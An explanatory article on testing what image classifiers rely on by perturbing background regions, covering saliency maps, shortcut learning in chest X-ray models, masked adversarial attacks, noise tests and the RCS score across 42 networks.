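# Testing what an image classifier relies on by perturbing non-salient regions

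## What it means for a classifier to rely on the right part of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which part of a picture the classifier relied on. A classifier can label nearly every photograph of a gull correctly by relying on the sea behind the bird, then fail on a gull in a car park.

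One way to test whether a classifier relies on the right part of an image is to leave the important part alone, change the rest, and see whether the predicted label changes. But "the important part" can mean at least three things.

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a colour photograph 224 pixels on each side as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Much of the research on what classifiers rely on concerns convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes their standard design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the previous layer's output, sets negative responses to zero (the ReLU operation), and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. The last layers combine the feature maps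 into one number for each class.

That number is the class's logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

If a classifier gives "waterbird" a logit of 2.0 and "landbird" a logit of 0.5, the probabilities are 82% and 18%, and it predicts "waterbird". These probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so a class can gain probability just because another class's logit fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits rather than probabilities when they generated images typical of a class.

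During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters to reduce a penalty for wrong or low-confidence labels. The penalty depends only on the label, so the classifier can learn to use bird pixels, water pixels or both, as long as they help predict the label.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that someone can alter a trained network's prediction almost at will by optimising a change to the image that is too faint for a person to see. The paper introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with a simple linear score, a weighted sum of the $n$ input numbers. If an attacker can shift each number by at most $\epsilon$, and shifts each by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the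 average size of a weight. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, the setting in their best-known demonstration, and every weight of size 0.01, the score over 150,528 numbers rises by about 10.5, which is seven times the gap of 1.5 in the bird example. If the attacker picks the directions by coin toss instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is around 0.03.

Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are close enough for the same trick to work. The recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the training penalty with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel one small step in the direction that raises the penalty. The network need not even have learned anything. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in convolutional networks with random weights, under mild conditions on their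 shape, a single gradient step flips a two-way decision with probability at least 95%. The step is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the size of the image, where $d$ is the number of input numbers. (An attacker can also confine the change to chosen pixels; that is a masked attack.)

### How a saliency map comes about

A saliency map is a heat map that assigns each pixel a score for its importance to a classifier's output. There are many methods for producing these maps, and they compute rather different things.

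The simplest saliency map is the input-gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. Near a given image, the logit is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and the slope for each pixel is the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. The map shows their absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A bright spot marks a pixel where a tiny change would change the logit a lot.

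Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like object parts and the layout of the image still survives. For a class $c$, it takes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and averages these into one weight, $\alpha_k^c$. It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and discards whatever is negative:

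$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The remaining values are evidence in favour of the class, but the map they form is coarse. In VGG, a widely used network, the last layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The map looks smooth and precise when stretched over the photograph, but it is too coarse to show the outline of a bird's bill or a small lesion.

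Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability means the covered patch mattered. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the prediction to "tennis ball". They designed the procedure to test whether a network locates the object or just uses its surroundings, and they concluded that it locates the object, though the figure supporting that conclusion has only three example images. The map can also change with the filler used to cover the patch. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, blurs a moving window of a mammogram instead of using a grey square.

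*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.

Two saliency maps can disagree about the same decision without either being wrong. An input gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, while occlusion measures the effect of removing a whole patch.

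### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue, such as the sea behind the gull, that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of deep learning as "shortcut learning" and treated them as symptoms of one underlying problem. Two of the most cited cases involve chest X-rays.

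In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital alone strongly predicted the label. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it (guessing gives 0.5). The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

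Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two sources. Its heat maps highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This shows only that the cue was available, because a different network diagnosed pneumonia. Better evidence comes from training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The overall share of pneumonia was the same in both sets, so the extra performance must have come from recognising the hospital.

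The second case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of classifier that other groups were reporting as highly accurate. The positive images came from one collection (largely figures in scientific papers) and the negative ones from another, so any difference in style between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. The classifiers lost about half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the lettering that marks the patient's left or right side.

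After a map suggested that the model relied on the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The odds of COVID-19 that the model assigned to the negative image rose about a millionfold, and those for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few changed the output as much. This area-matched control matters because almost any edit to an image changes the output somewhat. The figures come from only one pair of images, but the logic is sound because changing the suggested cue altered the output.

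### Three regions that go by the name "salient"

People who write about the salient region of an image may have any of three regions in mind.

- The annotated region consists of the pixels that people mark as the object or the lesion. The rest is background (in a medical image, the non-lesion pixels). This region depends on the picture and the annotator, and would be the same if no classifier existed.
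- The highlighted region consists of the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest for a given decision. Another recipe for the map may give another region.
- The region that the decision depends on is a fact about the classifier and the image together. Nobody can read it off directly. Researchers infer it from what happens when they change things.

Localisation, the overlap between the region a map highlights and the annotated region, has long been confused with faithfulness, which is how well the map identifies the pixels that affect the output under a stated intervention. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a method that found objects without location labels, but a good box is only evidence of localisation. *Localization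 Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) separates the two properties. In its study of brain scans, a network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, while the peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour only 7% of the time. These figures don't show whether the network used other tissue or the map was inaccurate.

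A gull on the sea shows how all three regions can come apart in one picture. The picture could come from Waterbirds, a standard test set whose makers cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes it, 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Now take an invented classifier, simple enough to work through by hand, in which the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit is

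$$z = 4\min(w, 1) + 0.5\,b - 3$$

Here $w$ is the amount of water texture in the background and $b$ is the evidence from the bird's bill. Suppose this picture has $w = 2$ and $b = 1$. Then $z = 1.5$, and the classifier outputs "waterbird" with 82% probability.

An annotator outlines the whole gull, and an input-gradient map highlights the bill, which is inside that outline. The map misses the water because the water term is flat above 1, so a slight change to $w$ doesn't affect $z$, while a slight change to $b$ does. Yet the decision depends on the water. Putting the gull in front of a forest, so that $w = 0$, lowers $z$ to −2.5 and changes the prediction to landbird. Erasing the bill instead gives $z = 1.0$, which is still a waterbird. Covering part of the sea with a small grey square would also miss this dependence, since hiding a tenth of the sea only lowers $w$ to 1.8 and leaves $z$ unchanged.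 Sundararajan and colleagues use the same flat-topped function to show that a gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output.

A trained network may rely on both the object and the background. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gives about 60% accuracy on the rare pairings, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would get nearly all of these images wrong, while one that used only the bird would do about as well on them as on the other images, so 60% accuracy suggests a mixture of the two.

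Sensitivity is how much the output moves when someone changes given pixels in a given way. Reliance is how much the decision on the unaltered image depends on the content of given pixels. People usually want to know about reliance, but they can only measure sensitivity. In the gull picture, sensitivity to a faint ripple in the water is zero and sensitivity to a change of scene is large, so a sensitivity figure means little unless we know which change produced it.

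### The test and three readings of it

The tester leaves every pixel of the salient region unchanged, alters only pixels outside it, by attack, noise, filling or replacement, and checks whether the classifier's decision changes. The tester has to say whether "salient" refers to the annotated region or the region highlighted by a saliency map. Protecting the annotated region tests the classifier, while protecting the highlighted region also tests the saliency map.

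If the decision does change, some researchers conclude that the classifier was using the wrong features, as it clearly was when its label for the gull changed to landbird in front of a forest. Others reply that the test has measured only sensitivity to one kind of change. This objection has merit when the change is an optimised attack, because networks with random weights are vulnerable to those too. A third view is that the test can penalise a classifier for using context that is legitimate evidence. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, treat heavy use of the background as a fault, but they give an example of such evidence, a lit matchstick. The flame is not part of the match, but its glare can hide the match completely, and the flame is then the best evidence available.

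## How a test outside the salient region is built and scored

Every test of this kind feeds the classifier an altered image of the form

$$x' = x + d \odot (1 - m)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $d$ is the change, and $m$ is the mask, an array the size of the image with a 1 at every protected pixel and a 0 everywhere else. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so pixels where $m$ is 1 stay the same. Some masks are soft, with values between 0 and 1, so a pixel where $m$ is 0.7 gets 30% of the change. The tester has to choose both $d$ and $m$, and either choice can determine the result.

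### The masked attack

The usual way to optimise $d$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the single gradient step from the previous section many times, in smaller steps, and it needs full access to the network's weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, confined it to the background. The masked version runs as follows:

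1. Start with $d = 0$, or with small random values outside the mask.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss (the penalty for a wrong label) with respect to every pixel of the current altered image.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient value, multiply it by a step size $\alpha$, and add the result to $d$.
4. Set $d$ back to zero wherever the mask is 1.
5. Clip. No entry of $d$ may exceed the budget $\epsilon$ in either direction, and no pixel may leave the valid range from 0 to 1.
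6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the label changes.

In one line, with $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, and leaving out the clip to the valid range:

$$d \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(d + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x + d,\, y)\big) \odot (1 - m)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a background pixel that starts at 0.50 and always has a positive gradient rises to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays there. If it starts at 0.99, it stops at 1.00. A pixel on the object never changes.

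Doing step 4 inside the loop should make the attack stronger. An attacker could instead run PGD on the whole image and restore the object afterwards, as Rothberg and colleagues do when they generate training images, but PGD would then optimize the background changes jointly with object changes that the attacker discards. For their demonstration on Inception v3, a large convolutional network, they set the budget to zero inside a box around the object from the start. On nine photographs, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002.

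An attacker may need to change only a small part of the image, so this result is less damning than it looks. In the linear example from the previous section, changing every number moved the score seven times as far as necessary. Changing about 14% of the numbers would have been enough, and those numbers need not be cues for anything.

The attack can also miss a cue that matters. In the invented gull picture, every water pixel has a zero gradient, so PGD doesn't change the water and the tester would wrongly report that the background is harmless. Testers usually try to keep an attack from getting stuck by starting it from random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so an unlucky start rarely made the attack on their networks much weaker. Restarts wouldn't help with the gull, because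 no faint change removes half of the water.

A masked attack therefore tests only whether PGD can find a faint background change, tailored to this network, that flips this decision.

### Noise, fills and new backgrounds

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each unprotected pixel, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that sets the strength. This tests whether the classifier's decision stays the same when the background becomes grainy. Singla and colleagues assume that if a model doesn't use a region's content, noise there should have no effect, so a drop in accuracy means that the model does use it. However, a network may react to the added grain rather than to the loss of the original content. Noise can also fail to remove a cue. At moderate strength, a noisy sea still looks like a sea, and a classifier that relies on the sea's colour may be unaffected.

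In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) chose to add noise to regions rather than black them out, partly because noise preserves content. Their masks were imprecise, and noise that spills onto the object does less damage than blacking out part of it. They also worried that a network that has never seen blacked-out regions might fail because the image is unfamiliar, regardless of what the region had contained.

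In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show that this worry is justified. They blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet (a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The model labeled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. With half of the patches removed, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Labels changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, as in the tests described here. A tester who blacks out the background may therefore be measuring how the model responds to black patches rather than how much it relies on the background.

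One way around this is to retrain the network. When Jain and colleagues retrained theirs on images with half of the patches removed, its predictions became much more stable, but a tester who does this is examining a different network from the one in use. A vision transformer is a better option because it cuts the image into patches and processes each as a separate item (a token), so the tester can drop the background tokens without putting anything in their place. In the same study, the transformer often gave the same label after large parts of the image were removed.

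Grey fill and blur have the same problem as black fill, but to a lesser degree. Blur also leaves broad colours and layout in place, so it mainly tests for reliance on fine detail.

Inpainting replaces a region with plausible content, either from a generative model or by interpolation from nearby pixels. It suits a small suspected cue, such as the lettering on a chest X-ray, and shows whether the classifier's decision holds when ordinary-looking content replaces the cue. It fails when the surroundings contain the same cue, because the fill is based on them. A patch of sea inpainted from the sea around it will still be sea, so the test will not detect that the classifier relies on sea.

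A background swap moves the object into another scene to test whether the classifier still recognises it there. That scene usually has an object of its own, which must be removed first. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes one pipeline in which a detector finds this object, a generative model fills the hole it leaves, and the software pastes in the new one. The paper uses these composites for training, but they would work equally well for testing. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) runs a swap test on ImageNet, with each object on a randomly chosen background.

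Pasting an object onto a new background can itself lower accuracy, because the cut-out may lose a leg, keep a rim of the old scene, or be lit from the wrong side. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pasted each object either onto a background from a random class or onto a different background from its own class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random-class backgrounds. About 14 points of the almost 20-point drop therefore occurred even when the background still fitted the label. Only the remaining 6 points, which Xiao and colleagues call the BG-Gap, reflect the change in the background's class.

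Even the BG-Gap mixes two effects. A random background takes away evidence for the right class and usually adds evidence for a wrong one.

### Where masks come from

Boxes are the easiest masks to make, but they protect any background in their corners. Rothberg and colleagues took theirs from a small detection network and admit that the boxes were imperfect, so some of the pixels they attacked as background belonged to the object. For small images, they protected the middle of the picture instead.

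Segmentations follow the object's outline. Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, paid people who had passed a qualifying test to draw outlines on about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. Human outlines are also inexact. The researchers mixed in images that already had reference outlines, and for visual attributes such as a beak or wheels, the area shared by the worker's outline and the reference averaged 74.5% of their combined area.

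Outlining objects in a million images would cost too much, so Singla and Feizi had people judge neurons instead. They took a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks and picked, for each class, the five neurons in its second-to-last layer that contributed most to that class. For each neuron, five workers looked at the images that activated it most strongly and decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or background. The neuron counted as core if most of them chose "main object", and as spurious otherwise. Singla and Feizi then rescaled the neuron's feature map to run from 0 to 1 and resized it to fit the photograph. The result, called a neural activation map, served as a soft mask. If an image has several core neurons, its core mask takes the highest value among their maps at each pixel.

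These masks fall between annotated and highlighted regions, because people decided what each neuron stood for but a network selected the pixels to mark. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) goes further and cuts out the foreground with a thresholded Grad-CAM map from a separate, smaller network. Such a mask may be convenient, but it shows neither where people see the object nor what the classifier under test highlights.

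Neural activation maps tend to cover the most distinctive part of an object and leave the rest exposed. If the mask covers a dog's head, then "background" noise lands on its body, and the tester will blame the background for a failure that came from damaging the dog. Singla and colleagues dealt with this when they extended the method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a dataset named Salient ImageNet-1M. They enlarged each core mask by dilation, which replaces every value with the highest value in a small square around it:

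$$[\mathrm{dil}(m)]_{p,q} = \max_{u,v \in [-k,\,k]} m_{p+u,\,q+v}$$

They dilated the mask 15 times with a 5 by 5 pixel square ($k = 2$). Each round moves the mask's edge out by two pixels, so the mask grows by 30 pixels on every side. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 100 by 100 pixel mask with room to grow would go from covering 20% of the image to covering 51%.

The drawback is that 30 pixels of real background no longer receive noise, including the water that touches a ship's hull or the branch under a bird's feet. The test overstates a classifier's dependence on the background when the mask is tight and understates it when the mask is loose.

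### From two accuracies to one score

Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise inside it. The names are easy to mix up. Each one refers to the region that stays clean. Singla and colleagues define core accuracy as

$$\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{x \in D_i} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x + \sigma\, z \odot (1 - \tilde{c})) = i\big]$$

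Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $D_i$ the test images of class $i$ that have a core mask, $h$ the classifier, $z$ random noise and $\tilde{c}$ the dilated core mask. The bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The formula for spurious accuracy uses $\tilde{c}$ in place of $1 - \tilde{c}$. The value of $\sigma$ is 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range.

This revision of the test seems to have changed the result. Singla and Feizi originally added noise to the masks of the spurious neurons, which often overlapped the object, and computed the two accuracies on different sets of images. In that version, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions, so Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks didn't distinguish between the two. In the revised test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had 84.5% accuracy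 with noise outside the core and 57.6% with noise inside it. The set of classes also grew between the two versions, so the masks may not explain all of the difference.

The raw gap between the two accuracies is a poor way to compare classifiers, because some lose little accuracy wherever the noise is added. ConViT-B, a vision transformer, scored 93.83% with noise outside the core and 91.07% with noise inside it. The gap is under 3 points, but accuracies this high leave no room for a large one.

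Relative core sensitivity (RCS) corrects for this. Write $C$ for core accuracy, $S$ for spurious accuracy and $a$ for their mean, which stands in for general robustness to noise. Now hold $a$ fixed and ask how far apart $C$ and $S$ could be. If $a$ is at most 0.5, the widest gap comes from pushing $S$ down to 0, which puts $C$ at $2a$. If $a$ is at least 0.5, $C$ reaches its ceiling of 1 first, which leaves $S$ at $2a - 1$ and a gap of $2(1 - a)$. Both cases fit into one expression, and RCS divides the actual gap by it:

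$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(a,\, 1 - a)}$$

Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on their dataset and measured a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%, a gap of 39.90 points. The mean of the two accuracies is 32.07%, so the widest possible gap is twice that, 64.14 points, and RCS is 39.90 / 64.14, or about 0.62. (They report 0.624, an average over four training runs.) For ConViT-B, the widest possible gap is 15.10 points and RCS is 0.18.

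RCS runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise in the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object. When $a$ is below 0.5, RCS equals $(C - S)/(C + S)$, which depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies. A classifier with accuracies of only 5.2% and 1.2% would therefore also score about 0.62. When $a$ is above 0.5, RCS depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. Because a classifier can have a high RCS and still perform poorly, it makes sense to report both accuracies alongside the score.

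The formula came from Moayeri and colleagues, who call it relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise in the foreground, and $\bar{a}$ is their mean. The two scores have the same form but are not interchangeable in practice. RFS uses human outlines with no dilation, covers ten broad classes, and requires a new final layer for each network. Moayeri and colleagues also compute a version for single images, using the probability of the correct class instead of accuracy.

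### Controls

A result from outside the object means little until the tester has run the same perturbation inside it. RCS and RFS include this comparison, but reports of masked attacks often omit it. Rothberg and colleagues come closest by also attacking the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the loss of their ordinary classifier rose from 0.21 to 2.96 under the background attack and to 54 under the whole-image attack. An attack on the object alone, with the same budget and number of steps, would be a better comparison.

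The two regions also differ in size. In the linear example, the effect of an attack is proportional to the number of pixels it can reach, so attacking a background that fills 80% of the picture has four times the effect of attacking the object. To remove this advantage, the tester can add an area-matched control, like the random patches in the COVID-19 study, by also attacking a piece of background with the same size and shape as the object. Jaheen does something similar with mammograms, filling in the lesion from surrounding tissue and then doing the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This control is impossible when the image has no matching region, which happened for 69 of the 1,345 images with a cancer and always happens when the object fills most of the frame.

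Moayeri and colleagues handled size differently, by repeating their analysis with noise scaled to the same total magnitude (the square root of the summed squares) in both regions. The trends hardly changed, which makes region size less of a concern for random noise. The same control wouldn't fully rule out an effect of size in an optimised attack, because an attacker has more pixels to choose from in the larger region and so keeps an advantage there even at equal magnitude.

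The noise strength should also be varied. Moayeri and colleagues used seven levels, with $\sigma$ from about 0.12 to 0.82, and ten random draws per image at each level. As the noise grew, RFS stayed roughly constant for ResNets but rose for transformers, so a comparison at a single level could favour either family. The effect of noise also differs between classes. Singla and Feizi's ResNet-50 correctly labelled every clean picture of an ostrich and of a triumphal arch, but with very strong noise on the spurious regions ($\sigma = 2$), it recognised about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches.

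The last control is a copy of the network with random weights. It has learned nothing about birds or water, so any vulnerability can't come from a learned cue. As the previous section mentioned, there is a proof that one gradient step usually flips the output of random convolutional networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) had shown the same for two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper ones. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to the networks being very close to linear around an input.

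These proofs let the attacker change the whole image. For a linear function, if the attacker can change only a fraction $f$ of the pixel values, the smallest change that flips the decision grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{f}$, so protecting three quarters of the image only doubles it. A masked attack should therefore often succeed on a random network too, and it is more useful to compare how large a change each network needs. If the trained network flips at about the same size of change as its random copy, the flip is not evidence that the trained network learned to rely on the background.

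Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random network with enough layers computes almost the same output for every input, so an attacker can't flip its prediction. If the control is a very deep random copy and it resists the attack, that doesn't show that the trained network's weakness was learned.

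## The view that failure under background changes exposes reliance on the wrong features

Some researchers conclude that a classifier that fails the test relies on the wrong features. They argue that the object is still in plain view and none of its pixels have changed, so the right label hasn't changed either. If the classifier now gives a different label, it must have been using something other than the object.

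The argument rests on the premise of Singla and colleagues from the previous section that noise in a region a model doesn't use should have no effect. This is hard to deny, because a function that ignores some of its inputs gives the same output whatever values those inputs take. It follows that if noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model uses that region. But a classifier that keeps its accuracy may still use the background, because noise doesn't always remove a cue.

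The claim that a classifier relies on the wrong features when it uses the background requires a definition of "wrong". Singla and colleagues call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. In the network they examined, a neuron that probably responds to mountains was core for the classes mountain, valley and volcano, and spurious for ski, marmot and Alpine ibex. A classifier that recognises marmots by the mountains around them can fail on a photo of a marmot in a zoo.

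Wang and Lu (2026) still use this premise in *Inference Dynamics*. They count a cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers that class's logit, and infer that the classifier relies on the cue. They compare each image with a matched copy that lacks the cue, and discard pairs where the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces of editing. This is a more careful test than adding noise, because it removes the cue and changes little else.

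### A small early attack

In 2019, Rothberg and colleagues tried the most aggressive version of the test, the attack on Inception v3 described in the previous section. They altered only the background and limited how much each pixel could change, a combination that nobody had tried before, as far as they knew. Over nine photographs, the attack cut the mean probability of the correct class from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was not among the network's top ten predictions for any of them. The network labelled a hen as a potter's wheel, an iPod as a paper towel and a great white shark as a parachute. On average the attack changed 49% of the pixels, but for a picture of a hammer 15.5% was enough.

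Rothberg and colleagues also attacked two small networks of their own. Accuracy fell from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They concluded that convolutional networks are often too sensitive to the background.

The Inception experiment used only nine images, which is too few to support much. One was a kite that the network mistook for an umbrella even before the attack, giving the correct class a probability of 0.001. Without that image, the starting average is 0.80. The imperfect boxes are another weakness. The experiment also had no matching attack on the object alone, so the results can't show whether the background was more or less vulnerable than the object.

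The MNIST result is the weakest support for this view, although it looks the most dramatic. An MNIST digit is a light shape in the middle of a black square, and for small images the attack changed only the area outside the middle. That area looks much the same for every digit, so a classifier can learn hardly any cues from it. Changing it still reduced accuracy to almost zero. An optimised attack on a region can evidently succeed even when the classifier has learned no cue there, and the same could be true of the hen and the shark.

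### Sorting core from spurious features

Random noise is a fairer test, since nobody has tailored it to the network. But to use it on hundreds of classes, testers need to know where the core region is in many thousands of images. Singla and Feizi got this information by asking workers to judge neurons. For each neuron, the workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heat maps, next to a description of the class and three sample photographs. They also saw versions of the images that an algorithm had altered to increase the neuron's output, which helped when a heat map was ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

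The first round covered 232 classes, chosen partly because networks classified them especially well or poorly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious. In 93 classes, at least one neuron was spurious. For space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, the five neurons that contributed most to the class were all spurious.

Singla and colleagues then covered the other 768 ImageNet classes. Across all 1,000 classes, the workers judged 4,370 class-neuron pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. At least one of the five neurons was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. In a second study, workers checked whether each neuron's heat maps picked out the same thing across 15 images of the class. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the core pairs and 86.8% of the spurious ones. The lower rate for spurious pairs was one reason for revising the scoring to count everything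 outside the core mask as background instead of relying on separate spurious masks.

About 87% of the pairs were core, so this network's strongest evidence for a class usually came from the object. The true share of spurious features is probably higher than 13%, though, because Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons at ranks four and five than at the top, and nobody looked past the fifth. The neurons also all came from one adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the annotation will miss any cue that another network uses and this one doesn't.

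The masks made it possible to test single cues, and the class "drake" (a male duck) is probably the best example for this view. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the drake pictures correctly. Noise over any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. By the premise above, this network recognises drakes mainly by their surroundings.

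Drakes were not the only such case. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, the drop from noise on some spurious region was at least 20% higher than the drop from noise on some core region. This way of counting favors the view, because it compares the most damaging spurious region in a class with the least damaging core region. The spurious masks also often overlapped the object, so noise on the object itself may have caused part of the drop. Differences in the total amount of noise don't seem to explain the pattern, since Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made that amount roughly equal.

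The effect of background noise depends on the network as well as the picture. For the class "mountain tent", noise on one background feature reduced the accuracy of a version of CLIP (a model from OpenAI that matches images with captions) from 87.7% to 12.3%. The same noise on the same pictures reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, only from 95.4% to 84.6%.

### Forty-two networks

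In 2022 Singla and colleagues ran the revised test on 42 pretrained networks, including ResNets and other convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, and networks that learned features without labels. The four CLIP models classified images "zero-shot", choosing the class whose caption best fit the image, with no training on ImageNet labels.

RCS, defined in the previous section, is higher when noise on the object does more damage relative to noise on the background. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The two CLIP transformers scored lowest, averaging 0.13, while the CLIP ResNets averaged 0.25. Adversarially trained ResNets scored 0.38, compared with 0.44 for ordinary ones, which surprised Singla and colleagues because adversarial training is meant to make networks more reliable. Network size had little consistent effect.

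| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise outside the core | Accuracy with noise inside the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | convolutional | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | convolutional | 87.6% | 81.9% | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
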